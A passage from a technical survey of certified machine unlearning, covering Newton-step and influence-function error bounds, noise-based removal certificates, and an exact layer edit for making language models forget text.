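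The second equality holds because H_R(θ̂)v = Δ by the definition of v. The residual therefore comes entirely from the change in the Hessian along the step, so it is zero for a quadratic loss.

(Guo and colleagues use the Hessian at a single point between θ̂ and θ′ here. Such a point always exists for a function with one output, but not in general for a gradient, which has many. Rubinstein and Hopkins use the integral in their 2026 paper, which closes the gap and leaves the bound valid.)

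The next assumption limits how fast the Hessian can change. Suppose every input has length at most 1, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction θᵀx is γ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most γ times the change in the prediction. Moving the parameters by tv then changes each example's Hessian by at most γt‖v‖. The penalty's Hessian is constant and cancels. Summing over the *N* retained examples and integrating over *t* gives

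$$\|\nabla L_R(\theta')\|\le\tfrac12\gamma N\|v\|^2\le\gamma N\|v\|^2$$

Guo and colleagues use the looser bound on the right.

To bound the length of the step, we need the penalty. Since the losses are convex, it guarantees that the retained loss has curvature of at least λN in every direction, so ‖v‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖/(λN). The last assumption is that no example's gradient is longer than some number *C*. At the exact minimiser, the penalty's gradient balances the sum of the examples' gradients, so ‖θ̂‖ ≤ C/λ and therefore ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C. Putting these together gives the theorem. Dividing by the curvature λN, as in the first section, turns it into a bound on the distance to the retrained model:

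$$\|\nabla L_R(\theta')\|\le\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2N},\qquad \|\theta'-\theta_R\|\le\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^3N^2}$$

For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues take C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound on the gradient residual is 1/(λ²N). With λ = 0.01 and N = 10,000 retained examples, the bound is 1. The curvature is at least 100, so the updated parameters are within 0.01 of the retrained ones. With λ = 0.001, the bound on the residual rises to 100 and the lower bound on the curvature falls to 10, so the updated parameters are only guaranteed to be within 10 of the retrained ones.

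The same assumptions imply that the original model is at most 2C/(λN) from the retrained one, which is 0.02 when λ = 0.01 and 0.2 when λ = 0.001. The error bound for the Newton step is therefore half the bound for leaving the model unchanged when λ = 0.01, but fifty times larger when λ = 0.001. The Newton bound is the smaller of the two only when *N* exceeds 1/(2λ²), which is 5,000 examples for λ = 0.01 and 500,000 for λ = 0.001.

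This doesn't mean that the step itself is bad. Some of the slack is in the constants. Keeping the factor of ½ and using the exact value of γ for the logistic loss, about 0.096, reduces the first bound from 1 to 0.19. Most of it comes from assuming the worst about every example at once. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the step actually taken:

$$\|\nabla L_R(\theta')\|\le\gamma\,\|X_R\|\,\|v\|\,\|X_Rv\|$$

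Here X_R is the matrix of retained inputs and ‖X_R‖ is its largest singular value. In their logistic regression separating handwritten 3s from 8s, the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude higher than this bound, which was still far above the true gradient residual.

### Removing a batch

If we delete *m* examples with a single Newton step, their combined gradient can be *m* times as long, and so can the step. The error depends on the square of the step's length, so Guo and colleagues' bound becomes

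$$\|\nabla L_R(\theta')\|\le\frac{4\gamma m^2C^2}{\lambda^2(n-m)}$$

With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples retained, deleting ten examples raises the bound on the gradient residual from 1 to 100 and the bound on the distance from 0.01 to 1.

If we delete the examples one at a time and recompute the Hessian after each, the bound grows only in proportion to *m*. If the first deletion leaves a gradient residual u, subtracting the linear term uᵀθ from the retained loss makes the updated parameters an exact minimiser without changing the curvature. The proof then applies to the next deletion, and the total residual is the sum of the residuals from each deletion. For ten deletions the bounds are about 10 and 0.1, ten times smaller than for the batch, but the developer has to invert ten Hessians instead of one.

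The m² growth in error depends on all the deleted gradients pointing the same way, which is plausible for a batch of near-identical poisoned examples. In a random batch, the gradients partly cancel and the error grows more slowly.

### Requiring curvature only near the Newton step

The bound depends on λ so strongly because the penalty is the only guaranteed source of curvature across all parameter values. Without it, logistic regression isn't strongly convex, since its curvature falls towards zero exponentially as the parameters grow.

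Developers usually choose small penalties. Rubinstein and Hopkins note in the 2026 paper that the λ that gives the best test performance shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of training examples. They estimate that earlier bounds for removing *k* examples then scale as k²n/d², which grows with the dataset. With a million examples and 100 parameters, the bound for one deletion would be around 100, ignoring constants.

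Some earlier analyses required curvature only in part of the parameter space, such as the line between the original and retrained models. We can't check such a condition without knowing where the retrained model is, which is what the update is meant to estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins require curvature only around the Newton step's endpoint θ′, which we can compute. With ordinary distances (they also allow stretched ones), their three assumptions are:

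- Within a ball of radius *r* around θ′, the retained loss has curvature of at least *c* in every direction.
- At every point θ along the step from θ̂ to θ′, the vector [H_R(θ) − H_R(θ̂)]v has length at most *a*.
- The ratio a/c is less than *r*.

The retained loss then has a local minimum within a/c of θ′. If the loss is convex, that minimum is the retrained model. (Without convexity, it might not be the minimum that retraining would reach.)

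The proof begins with the same integral as before. By the second assumption, the gradient at θ′ has length at most *a*. Along any straight line outwards from θ′, the loss may fall at first, but with a slope no steeper than *a*. The curvature raises the slope by at least *c* per unit of distance, so the loss must be rising at any distance beyond a/c. The lowest point in the ball is therefore within a/c of the centre. The third assumption places this point strictly inside the ball, so it is a local minimum.

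This result gives a bound for the one-parameter example, which the earlier theorem doesn't cover because the example has no penalty. The curvature falls by 0.453 over a step of length 0.556, so *a* is about 0.25. Within 0.4 of the Newton estimate θ′, the curvature is at least 0.72. Since 0.25/0.72 = 0.35 is less than 0.4, the retrained parameter must be within 0.35 of θ′. The proof uses *a* only to bound the gradient at θ′, so we can compute that gradient and use it instead. It is 0.129, and with a ball of radius 0.16 this reduces the bound to 0.15, just above the true error of 0.138.

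The second assumption is also weaker than the usual one because it limits the Hessian's change only in the direction of the step. Most earlier proofs assumed a limit in every direction, which gave worse bounds when there were many parameters.

### Error rates for the two formulas

In the same paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the local theorem to a simple case: logistic regression with no penalty and *d* independent Gaussian inputs, where *k* and *d* are both much smaller than √n. They find how the error of the Newton step grows, and how the gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

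The table gives these rates multiplied by n², with rounded values for three cases. The values leave out constants and logarithms, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Quantity | Rate × n² | k = 1, d = 100 | k = 100, d = 100 | k = 900, d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton error, random forget set | kd | 100 | 10,000 | 8,100 |
| Newton error, worst forget set | k² + kd | 100 | 20,000 | 820,000 |
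| Newton–influence gap, random forget set | k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2} | 1,000 | 20,000 | 82,000 |
| Newton–influence gap, worst forget set | k² + k^{1/2}d^{3/2} | 1,000 | 20,000 | 810,000 |

When the gap between the influence function's estimate and the Newton step's is much larger than the Newton step's error, that gap is approximately the influence function's error. So for one deletion from a model with 100 parameters, the influence function's error is about ten times the Newton step's.

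Removing *k* random examples moves the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n. The influence function underestimates this change because it keeps the curvature of the deleted examples, which is a fraction k/n of the total, and leaves out each example's leverage, which averages about d/n. Multiplying the size of the change by each of these fractions gives the two terms in the gap for random forget sets.

For random forget sets, the Newton step is clearly better when *k* and *d* are very different, and the two errors are of similar order when *k* and *d* are close. For the worst forget set of 900 examples, the rates do not show an advantage for the Newton step. Both formulas ignore how the curvature of the retained examples changes, which can cause an error as large as the gap between the two formulas.

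With a million examples and 100 parameters, deleting one example moves the parameters by about 10⁻⁵. The Newton step has an error of about 10⁻¹⁰, and the influence function has an error of about 10⁻⁹, which is one ten-thousandth of the change. In the setting that the theorem covers, either formula is accurate enough for deleting one typical example. The choice matters more when the number of parameters *d* is comparable to the number of examples *n*, as it often is for a linear model trained on the outputs of a large network. The theorem doesn't cover that case, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates to hold there for random forget sets.

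### Rescaled influence functions

Influence estimates use the same inverse Hessian for every forget set, and the estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its members. This additivity makes it easy to search for the examples with the largest combined effect, for instance when looking for bad data.

Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise in their 2025 paper, the rescaled influence function. It computes the Newton step for deleting each example on its own and adds up the results:

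$$\theta_{\mathrm{RIF}}=\hat\theta+\sum_{i\in F}\frac{1}{1-h_i}H^{-1}g_i,\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

Here gᵢ is example *i*'s gradient, and pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for it. In logistic regression, each example's Hessian has rank one, so the Sherman-Morrison formula reduces each individual Newton step to a division by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's ridge leverage multiplied by its curvature factor.

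They compared the three estimates with refitted logistic regressions on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The inputs were word counts for the emails and outputs from networks with fixed weights for the other four datasets. The forget sets ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the data and included random sets and groups of similar examples. In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates matched both the Newton step and the actual changes in predictions and losses, while the influence function usually underestimated the changes.

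The influence function was least accurate when there were many parameters per example and the penalty was weak. On a dataset of dog and fish photographs, with 2,048 inputs and only 1,800 examples, it became accurate only under a strong penalty. On photographs of cats and dogs, it even put the forget sets in the wrong order when ranking them by effect. The rescaled estimate was less accurate on the sound recordings, and on film reviews when there were few examples per parameter.

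These results help explain a 2019 finding by Koh, Ang and colleagues that influence estimates were usually too small but still correlated well with the actual effects. The estimates are too small because the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) is always greater than 1. If this factor is similar for most examples, most estimates are too small by about the same proportion, so they still correlate with the actual effects. On the cat and dog photographs, the relationship between estimated and actual effects varied greatly with how the forget set was chosen, and the correlation broke down.

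As in ridge regression, adding up individual corrections leaves out any overlap between the deleted examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step when no single example dominates the Hessian and the overlaps between examples are small. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, they estimate that it works well for forget sets much smaller than n/√d.

Rescaling barely helps, however, when the removed examples are duplicates. The hundred copies in the previous section each have leverage 0.005, so rescaling increases the influence correction by only 0.5%, when it needs to double. The full Newton step is therefore worth computing for a suspected batch of near-identical poisoned examples.

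Large random forget sets cause a milder version of this problem. If we delete 100 numbers from an average of 1,000, the influence function makes 90% of the correction. Rescaling each example raises this to only 90.1%, because one example is a tiny part of the total curvature. In the 2026 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins also multiply the whole correction by n/(n − k), which gives 100.1% here. They call the result the doubly rescaled influence function. It is still additive for forget sets of a given size, and they prove that its gap from the Newton step grows no faster than the Newton step's own error. In their tests on random removals from synthetic data and film reviews, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the influence function and its singly rescaled version.

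### As many parameters as examples

Guo and colleagues' bound becomes useless if the number of parameters *p* grows in proportion to the number of examples *n*. With inputs of length at most 1, the data's own curvature stays roughly constant as *n* and *p* grow together, so λ must shrink like 1/*n* to keep the total penalty, λ*n*, from overwhelming it. The bound on the gradient residual, which scales as 1/(λ²*n*), then grows in proportion to *n*.

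Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, analyse this case for linear models with a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and Gaussian inputs of roughly constant length. They prove that, with high probability, the distance from the retrained model after *t* Newton steps is at most about

$$\left(\frac{m^3}{n}\right)^{2^{t-2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for every set of *m* deleted examples, as long as *m* is much smaller than the cube root of *n*. For one deletion, this is 1/√n after one step, 1/n after two and 1/n² after three. With 10,000 examples, it falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and then to 10⁻⁸.

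For one step the bound is m^{3/2}/√n, but in their simulations the error grew more like m/√n. Rubinstein and Hopkins' rate for random forget sets also gives m/√n if we extend it beyond the range they proved it for. Their rate is kd/n², where *k* is the number of examples removed (*m* above). Setting *d* equal to *n* turns this into k/n, and adjusting for the different scale of the inputs multiplies it by √n.

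Zou and colleagues conclude that one Newton step is not enough in this setting, even for a single deletion, but that two are enough when the number of deletions, *m*, is fixed. If *m* grows with *n*, their formula still requires two steps for *m* up to about the seventh root of *n*, and three when *m* grows as the fifth root.

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, conclude the opposite, that one step is enough. Their paper shares three authors with the earlier one and has nearly the same assumptions and bound on the one-step error. The disagreement is about the noise added to hide the remaining error so that the removal can be certified.

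Zou and colleagues require the probability of every possible outcome to stay within a factor of e^ε, with no allowance for exceptions on a typical dataset. They meet this requirement with Laplace noise, whose typical length is *p* times the error it has to hide, divided by ε. Pandey and colleagues use Gaussian noise, which needs a length of only about √p times the error, divided by ε. In this setting, a change of a given length in the parameters moves a typical new prediction by about that length divided by √n. With n = p = 10,000 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the effects on a prediction are:

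| Source of the change | After one Newton step | After two Newton steps |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining error in the update | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Laplace noise | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The Newton step is therefore accurate in both papers. The Laplace noise added after one step ruins the predictions, and its effect does not shrink as *n* grows. In Pandey and colleagues' simulations of logistic regression with n = p, the difference between the updated and retrained models' loss on new data stayed level with Laplace noise as *n* rose from 500 to 5,000, but fell roughly as 1/√n with Gaussian noise. Their guarantee of accurate predictions requires the number of deletions to stay below about the fourth root of *n*, which is 10 for 10,000 examples.

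Pandey and colleagues describe Zou and colleagues' earlier certificate as suboptimal, but the two certificates also guarantee different things. Under the newer one, distinguishing the updated model from the retrained one is at least as hard as distinguishing a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw from one with mean ε, where both have variance 1. At ε = 1, an investigator who wrongly flags 5% of retrained models could correctly flag at most 26% of updated ones. Under Zou and colleagues' certificate with the same ε, the limit is 13.6%. Gaussian noise can't meet this stricter definition at any scale, because the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under the two models grows without limit for extreme outcomes.

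Both papers support using one Newton step to remove harmful data, where the noise is usually unnecessary, at least when deleting a few examples from a model that fits their assumptions.

### When the two minimisers are far apart

All of these results concern small changes to the model. A Newton step can fail badly when the change is large, even if the loss is convex. Suppose a spam filter has a weight for a word that appears in 1,000 of a million training messages, and this weight alone determines the filter's predictions for those 1,000. Of these, 990 are labeled "spam", so the weight is ln 99, or about 4.60. The developer then finds that an attacker planted 980 of the spam messages. The remaining 20 messages are evenly split between spam and non-spam, so retraining on them would give a weight of 0.

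The model classifies these messages with 99% confidence, so the 20 retained ones have a total curvature of only 0.198, while the deleted ones have a combined gradient of −9.8. The Newton step therefore subtracts 49.5 from the weight and gives −44.9. The curvature there is almost zero, so a second step would be enormous. The influence function uses the curvature of all 1,000 messages and gives 3.61, which moves the weight far too little but is closer to 0 than the Newton step's result. A small forget set therefore doesn't guarantee a small change, since this one is less than 0.1% of the data.

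The gradient residual reveals the failure immediately. Its size was 9.8 before the step and is 10 after it.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, study repeated Newton steps for this situation. They add damping to the Hessian in proportion to the length of the current gradient. The damping prevents overshooting far from the minimum and fades as the gradient shrinks, so the last steps are nearly ordinary Newton steps. In the spam example, a simplified version that adds the size of the average gradient to the average curvature moves the weight from 4.60 to 3.61, 2.67, 1.79, 1.04, 0.49, 0.15, 0.02 and, on the eighth step, 0.0004.

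Their method applies to losses whose third derivative is at most *M* times the second, a condition they call quasi-self-concordance. *M* is 0 for squared error and 1 for logistic loss. This condition suits logistic regression better than a fixed limit on how fast the curvature changes, because it accounts for the curvature changing slowly in absolute terms where it is small.

They also bound how far apart the original and retrained models can be. With losses averaged over examples and a penalty of curvature μ, and with distances weighted by the retained inputs,

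$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_R\|\le\frac{\rho\,\pi(\theta_R)}{\mu}$$

Here ρ is the fraction of the data in the forget set, and π(θ_R) is the length of the forget set's average gradient plus the penalty's gradient, both evaluated at the retrained model. If the retrained model still predicts the deleted examples well, π is small apart from the penalty's part, and the two models are close. Harmful examples are often the difficult case, because the developer wants a model that no longer fits them.

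To get within a distance τ of the retrained model, the number of steps is at most of order

$$M\,\frac{\rho\,\pi(\hat\theta)}{\mu}+\log\frac{\rho\,\pi(\hat\theta)}{\mu\tau}$$

(Doikov and Koloskova state the theorem with the square root of the first term, but their proof gives the term itself.) The first term is the number of steps needed to get near the minimum. After that, extra accuracy adds only a logarithmic number of steps. Gradient descent can take far more steps when the penalty is small, because a similar logarithm is multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the data matrix and with 1/μ. But each Newton step takes more computation, because it requires computing a new Hessian and solving a linear system.

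## Certified removal in logistic regression and in linear layers on frozen features

A Newton step brings a logistic regression very close to the retrained model, but someone who can read the weights might still use the small remaining difference to infer what the developer deleted. Guo and colleagues turn this small error into a certificate by adding randomness during training. They draw a random vector *b*, with one entry per parameter, and add a linear term to the training loss:

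$$L_b(\theta)=L(\theta)+b^\top\theta$$

This technique, called loss perturbation, comes from a 2011 paper on differential privacy by Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate. The extra term adds a constant to the gradient of the loss but doesn't change its curvature, so the Newton step works as before.

After a deletion, the updated parameters θ′ leave a gradient residual *u* = ∇L_R(θ′) + b. Moving *u* to the other side gives

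$$\nabla L_R(\theta')+(b-u)=0$$

So θ′ is exactly the model that retraining would have produced if the random vector had been b − u instead of b. If u is short compared with the typical spread of b, then b and b − u are almost equally likely, and θ′ provides little evidence of whether the developer deleted anything.

When each entry of *b* comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Guo and colleagues prove that the removal is (ε, δ)-certified as long as

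$$\|u\|\le\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

This limit has to hold whatever *b* was. For δ = 0.0001, *c* is about 4.39.

In the earlier one-parameter example, retraining on nine examples gave a probability of 88.9%, while the Newton step gave 87.5% and left a gradient residual of −0.129. Retraining with the extra term 0.129θ would also have given 87.5%. To hide a residual of this size at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, σ must be at least 4.39 × 0.129, or 0.57. A draw of b = 0.57 would lower the retrained probability to 82.6%, and a draw of −0.57 would raise it to 95.2%. The noise has a large effect here because there are only nine examples. With 9,000, the same draw would move the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points.

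### A budget for removals

The developer chooses σ before knowing which examples people will ask to remove. This choice fixes the removal budget, σε/c, which is the largest total residual that the noise can hide. Residuals from successive deletions add up, so the developer keeps a running total, β. Each deletion increases β by the tighter bound from the previous section, which is computed from the Newton step actually taken. If β then exceeds σε/c, the developer retrains from scratch with a new *b* and resets β to zero.

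A larger σ gives a bigger budget but a noisier model. A stronger penalty shortens each step, so each deletion uses less of the budget, but too strong a penalty prevents the model from fitting the data. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, measured this trade-off for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST dataset. The table gives the initial accuracy and the average number of ordinary deletions before retraining.

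| Penalty λ | Accuracy, σ = 1 | Deletions, σ = 1 | Accuracy, σ = 10 | Deletions, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.6 | 91.9% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.8 | 93.2% | 9.3 |
| 0.001 | 95.8% | 16 | 95.4% | 132 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 92.6% | 1,640 |

The most accurate model supports about six deletions, while a model that is 1.4 percentage points less accurate supports 132. With σ = 10, a moderate penalty improves accuracy because it limits how far the random term can move the parameters.

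The number of supported deletions depends heavily on which bound the developer adds to the total. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 retained examples, the worst-case bound from the previous section is 1 per deletion. At σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is 0.23, too small for even one deletion. The bound computed from the actual step was several orders of magnitude smaller on the MNIST digits, so it allows correspondingly more deletions. It still greatly overstates the true residual, so a developer who follows the procedure will often retrain when the actual error is well within the budget. A developer who doesn't need a certificate can instead compute the true residual in one pass over the retained data.

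Some examples use up much more of the budget than others. Guo and colleagues ranked the training digits by the length of the Newton step needed to remove them. The ten with the longest steps were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, while the ten with the shortest were typical ones. The researchers suggest that outliers are harder to remove because the model tends to memorise their details. Mislabelled and planted examples are often outliers too, so removing a batch of them would probably use up the budget faster than fulfilling the same number of ordinary privacy requests.

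### Speed and accuracy in the original experiments

On the MNIST digits, removing an example took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training the model.

Guo and colleagues also tested linear models on frozen features, where a fixed network turns each input into a list of numbers. In one test, they used a million images from ten categories of LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs. The features came from an image network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs and then on the ImageNet dataset. Guo and colleagues trained ten logistic regressions on these features, one to recognise each category. Each classifier used only some of the negative examples, so a deletion did not always affect all ten.

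At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a model that supported over 10,000 removals was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. A removal took 0.48 seconds, while training took 124 seconds. The trade-off was similar on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with features from the language model RoBERTa. The ordinary model was 89.0% accurate on these reviews, and a removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for training.

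On LSUN, the error rate rises from 11.4% to 16.7%, a loss of accuracy that Guo and colleagues call small. The time saved depends on handling each request separately. Ten thousand removals at 0.48 seconds each take 80 minutes, whereas retraining once removes all 10,000 examples in about two minutes and keeps the accuracy of an ordinary model. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) note in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* that European law gives companies a month to comply with a deletion request. For linear models of this size, a company could usually collect a month's requests and retrain once. The certificate is more useful when a deletion has to take effect immediately.

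### What frozen features guarantee

In the LSUN and SST experiments, the certificate covers the whole model only if nobody asks to remove the data that trained the features. Only the last layer then depends on the removable data, and the theory of linear models applies to it in full, including exact removal if the layer is a ridge regression.

If the features are also trained on the removable data, the developer can train them with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues prove that if feature training is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and removal from the last layer is (ε₂, δ₂)-certified, the whole procedure gives (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal.

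They tested this on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits, with models that supported ten removals. They trained a small convolutional network with differential privacy and fitted a removable linear layer on its features. They compared this combined model with a network trained entirely with differential privacy, which needs no update after a deletion. At ε near 0.1, the combined model was 71.2% accurate and the fully private network 22.7%. The last layer needs much less noise than private training does, so it can partly correct for the noisy features. Removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than an hour and a half.

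Without differential privacy, a certificate for the last layer does not cover features that the forget set helped to train. The reference model is then a last layer retrained on the same features, not a network retrained without the forget set. Suppose one of a network's features is a detector for a small yellow square, learned from planted images. Removing the planted images from the last layer leaves the detector in place. If some retained images also activate it, the updated layer may still use it, and so may any new layer later trained on the same features.

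Tavory and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deletion request that need different guarantees. Someone who withdraws a label may be content for the model to keep the unlabelled input, but someone who withdraws a photograph usually wants the input removed too. One version of their method chooses its bins using all the inputs but no labels. Subtracting an example's contribution from the stored sums then removes its label exactly, but the input still affects where the bins are. The other version chooses the bins using a small random subset of the data, typically at most 1%. It removes both the input and the label exactly if the example is outside that subset, and rebuilds the model otherwise.

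With 0.5% of the data in the subset, the version that removes only labels came within two percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets. (SISA splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and retrains only the model whose part contained the deleted example.) On tasks with few classes, the label-only version's expected deletion time, including the occasional rebuild, was 4 to 483 times shorter than SISA's.

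### An exact edit inside a language model

The algebra of ridge regression can also give an exact formula for editing one linear layer inside a deep network. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, use it to make language models forget chosen text. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, they collect the layer's inputs on the forget text, X_f, and on the retain text, X_r. They then choose a matrix *D* of desired changes to the layer's outputs on the forget text. When the aim is to stop the model reproducing a text, *D* pushes the output away from the next word in that text. The edit *P* minimises

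$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2+\frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f-D\|^2+\mu\|P\|^2$$

where *r* and *s* are the numbers of retain and forget inputs, w_r and w_f are weights, and μ sets the size of the penalty. This is a ridge regression, so it has an exact solution:

$$P=\frac{w_f}{s}\,D\,X_f^\top A^{-1},\qquad A=\frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^\top+\frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^\top+\mu I$$

Batorski and colleagues then use the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury formula to calculate how the edit would change if one forget example were left out of X_f, with the weights and the other targets held fixed. The result matches that of solving the problem from scratch. They propose using this calculation to audit deletion requests.

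The calculation is exact, but it compares two edits of the same trained network. That network learned from the forget text in all its layers, through non-convex training, and the objective does not refer to the model that retraining would produce. The results show how much the edited network and the retrained model can differ. The table uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and MUSE, which tests the removal of news articles and Harry Potter books and is scored from 0 to 100.

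| Measure | Original | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% of authors: probability of forgotten answers | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| News: verbatim recall of forget text | 58.3 | 20.8 | 15.7 |
| News: knowledge of forget text | 62.9 | 33.3 | 24.0 |
| News: knowledge of retain text | 54.3 | 53.8 | 26.4 |
| Books: verbatim recall of forget text | 99.6 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Books: knowledge of forget text | 58.3 | 28.9 | 36.9 |
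| Books: knowledge of retain text | 67.0 | 74.5 | 65.6 |

On the news articles, the edited model shows less than half as much knowledge of the retain text as the retrained model. On the books, it reproduces less of the forget text than the retrained model but shows more knowledge of its content. On TOFU, the edited model gets a higher combined score than the retrained one because the benchmark rewards suppressing the forgotten answers further than retraining would.

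The edit still has practical advantages. It took about 20 seconds on MUSE, while the methods based on further training took between 18 minutes and just over an hour. Rounding the weights to 4 bits also did not undo the edit, though it restored much of the text that SimNPO, one of those slower methods, had suppressed.

### Adding the noise after the update

Sekhari and colleagues train the original model without noise. When a deletion request arrives, they take a Newton step and then add Gaussian noise to the parameters. If the loss on every example has curvature of at least μ, gradients no longer than *L* and a Hessian that changes at a rate of at most *M*, the standard deviation of the noise is

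$$\frac{2ML^2m^2}{\mu^3n^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

for *m* deletions from *n* examples. The first factor is a bound on the distance from the retrained model. Under their variant of the definition, the retrained model gets the same noise.

The procedure uses the trained parameters, the examples to delete and the stored Hessian, but not the retained data. The Hessian's size doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

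They use this method to study deletion capacity, the largest number of examples a developer can delete while keeping the expected test loss within 0.01 of the best possible, whichever examples are chosen. The noise in each parameter is proportional to m²/n², so with *d* parameters the noise vector has length about √d × m²/n². Keeping this length below a constant limits *m* to roughly n/d^{1/4}. Standard differentially private training needs noise proportional to m/n, which limits *m* to roughly n/d^{1/2}. With 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, the capacity is a tenth of the dataset for the Newton step and a hundredth for differential privacy.

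No method can have a capacity as large as the dataset, because deletion can make the data unrepresentative. Suppose a model estimates the probability of heads from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of which are heads. If people delete 200 of the heads, exact retraining gives 300/800, or 37.5%, instead of 50%. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems capacity is at most a constant fraction of *n*, even if the method can use all the retained data. This limit matters less for harmful examples, since deleting them should make the data more representative.

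Each request requires inverting a new Hessian, which takes on the order of d³ operations. Suriyakumar and Wilson avoid this by inverting the full-data Hessian once and reusing it, as influence functions do, and they prove that the error bound still grows as m²/n². On the MNIST digits, they deleted 5,000 examples in sequence, about 40% of the data. Their method was on average 2,045 times faster than the Newton method and 2,611 times faster than retraining, with little loss of test accuracy compared with the Newton method. However, they fixed the noise scale at 0.01, so the experiment is better evidence of the method's speed than of how much certification reduces accuracy.

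### Less noise for the same certificate

Three papers from 2026 examine how much noise a certificate really needs.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, point out that certified removal always compares an updated model with a retrained model that has the same retain set *R*, so the noise can depend on *R*. Differential privacy, by contrast, has to hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets, so its noise must suit the worst possible dataset. They define retain sensitivity as the largest change in the output, before noise, that could result from adding as many as *m* examples to *R* and then removing them.

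For the Newton step, the noise bound can use the retained loss's own minimum curvature, μ_R, instead of the guaranteed curvature μ. This multiplies the bound by (μ/μ_R)³. If the penalty guarantees a curvature of 0.001 and the retained data raise the minimum to 0.01, the developer can add one-thousandth as much noise. The reduction is largest when the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty often gives the most accurate model.

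They tested this on logistic regression with MNIST digits, reducing each image to 15 to 50 random combinations of its pixels so that the loss curved in every direction. With a weak penalty, the usual noise made predictions nearly random, while noise based on retain sensitivity kept accuracy close to that of retraining.

Unlike Sekhari and colleagues' method, this method needs the full retain set when the deletion request arrives. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the required curvature efficiently. Because the noise level depends on the retained records, the certificate does not protect those records.

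Benarroch and colleagues calculate the noise separately for each deletion request. Their method continues training on the remaining examples with noisy gradient steps, and adds more noise when the deleted example had larger gradients during the original training. They tested it on a ridge regression that predicts depth in photographs of rooms, with frozen features and 38,400 training examples. The noise needed was a median of 11 times smaller than a uniform level, and at least two times smaller for 98.9% of the examples. At ε = 0.1, the test error after removing one of five representative examples was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres in most cases, compared with 4.5 metres under a uniform bound. Errors near the top of that range would still make the predictions useless indoors. The certificate covers only the particular request, and the noise level reveals something about the deleted example.

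Benarroch and colleagues also found that Guo and colleagues' certificate can fail when training stops early, because the Newton step leaves behind the gradient that training had not yet eliminated. After 1,000 training steps, ε was about 4,000, which guarantees nothing, and the certificate became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. A developer could instead solve a ridge regression with 1,537 parameters directly and remove examples exactly, with no noise.

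Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, ask how accurate any certified method could be. Even without deletions, a model trained on n examples has an expected test loss about 1/n above the best possible. The table shows the additional loss from deletion for a million training examples, 1,000 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 0. The values omit constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

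| Method | Additional loss | 100 deletions | 10,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Newton step with noise | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |
| Retraining | (m/n)² | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| Best possible | (m/n)²e^{−2ε/(d+2)} | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

The noisy Newton step is as good as retraining for 100 deletions, but its noise becomes the main source of error at 10,000. Retraining is essentially optimal unless ε is larger than about *d*, so the main reason to use a certified shortcut is to save computation.

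When ε is much larger than *d*, Regehr and colleagues' algorithm does better than retraining, but only by keeping information from the deleted examples. It usually returns a model close to the original, which such a weak guarantee allows, so the certificate would be of no use to a developer removing harmful data.

### Settings chosen with the deleted data

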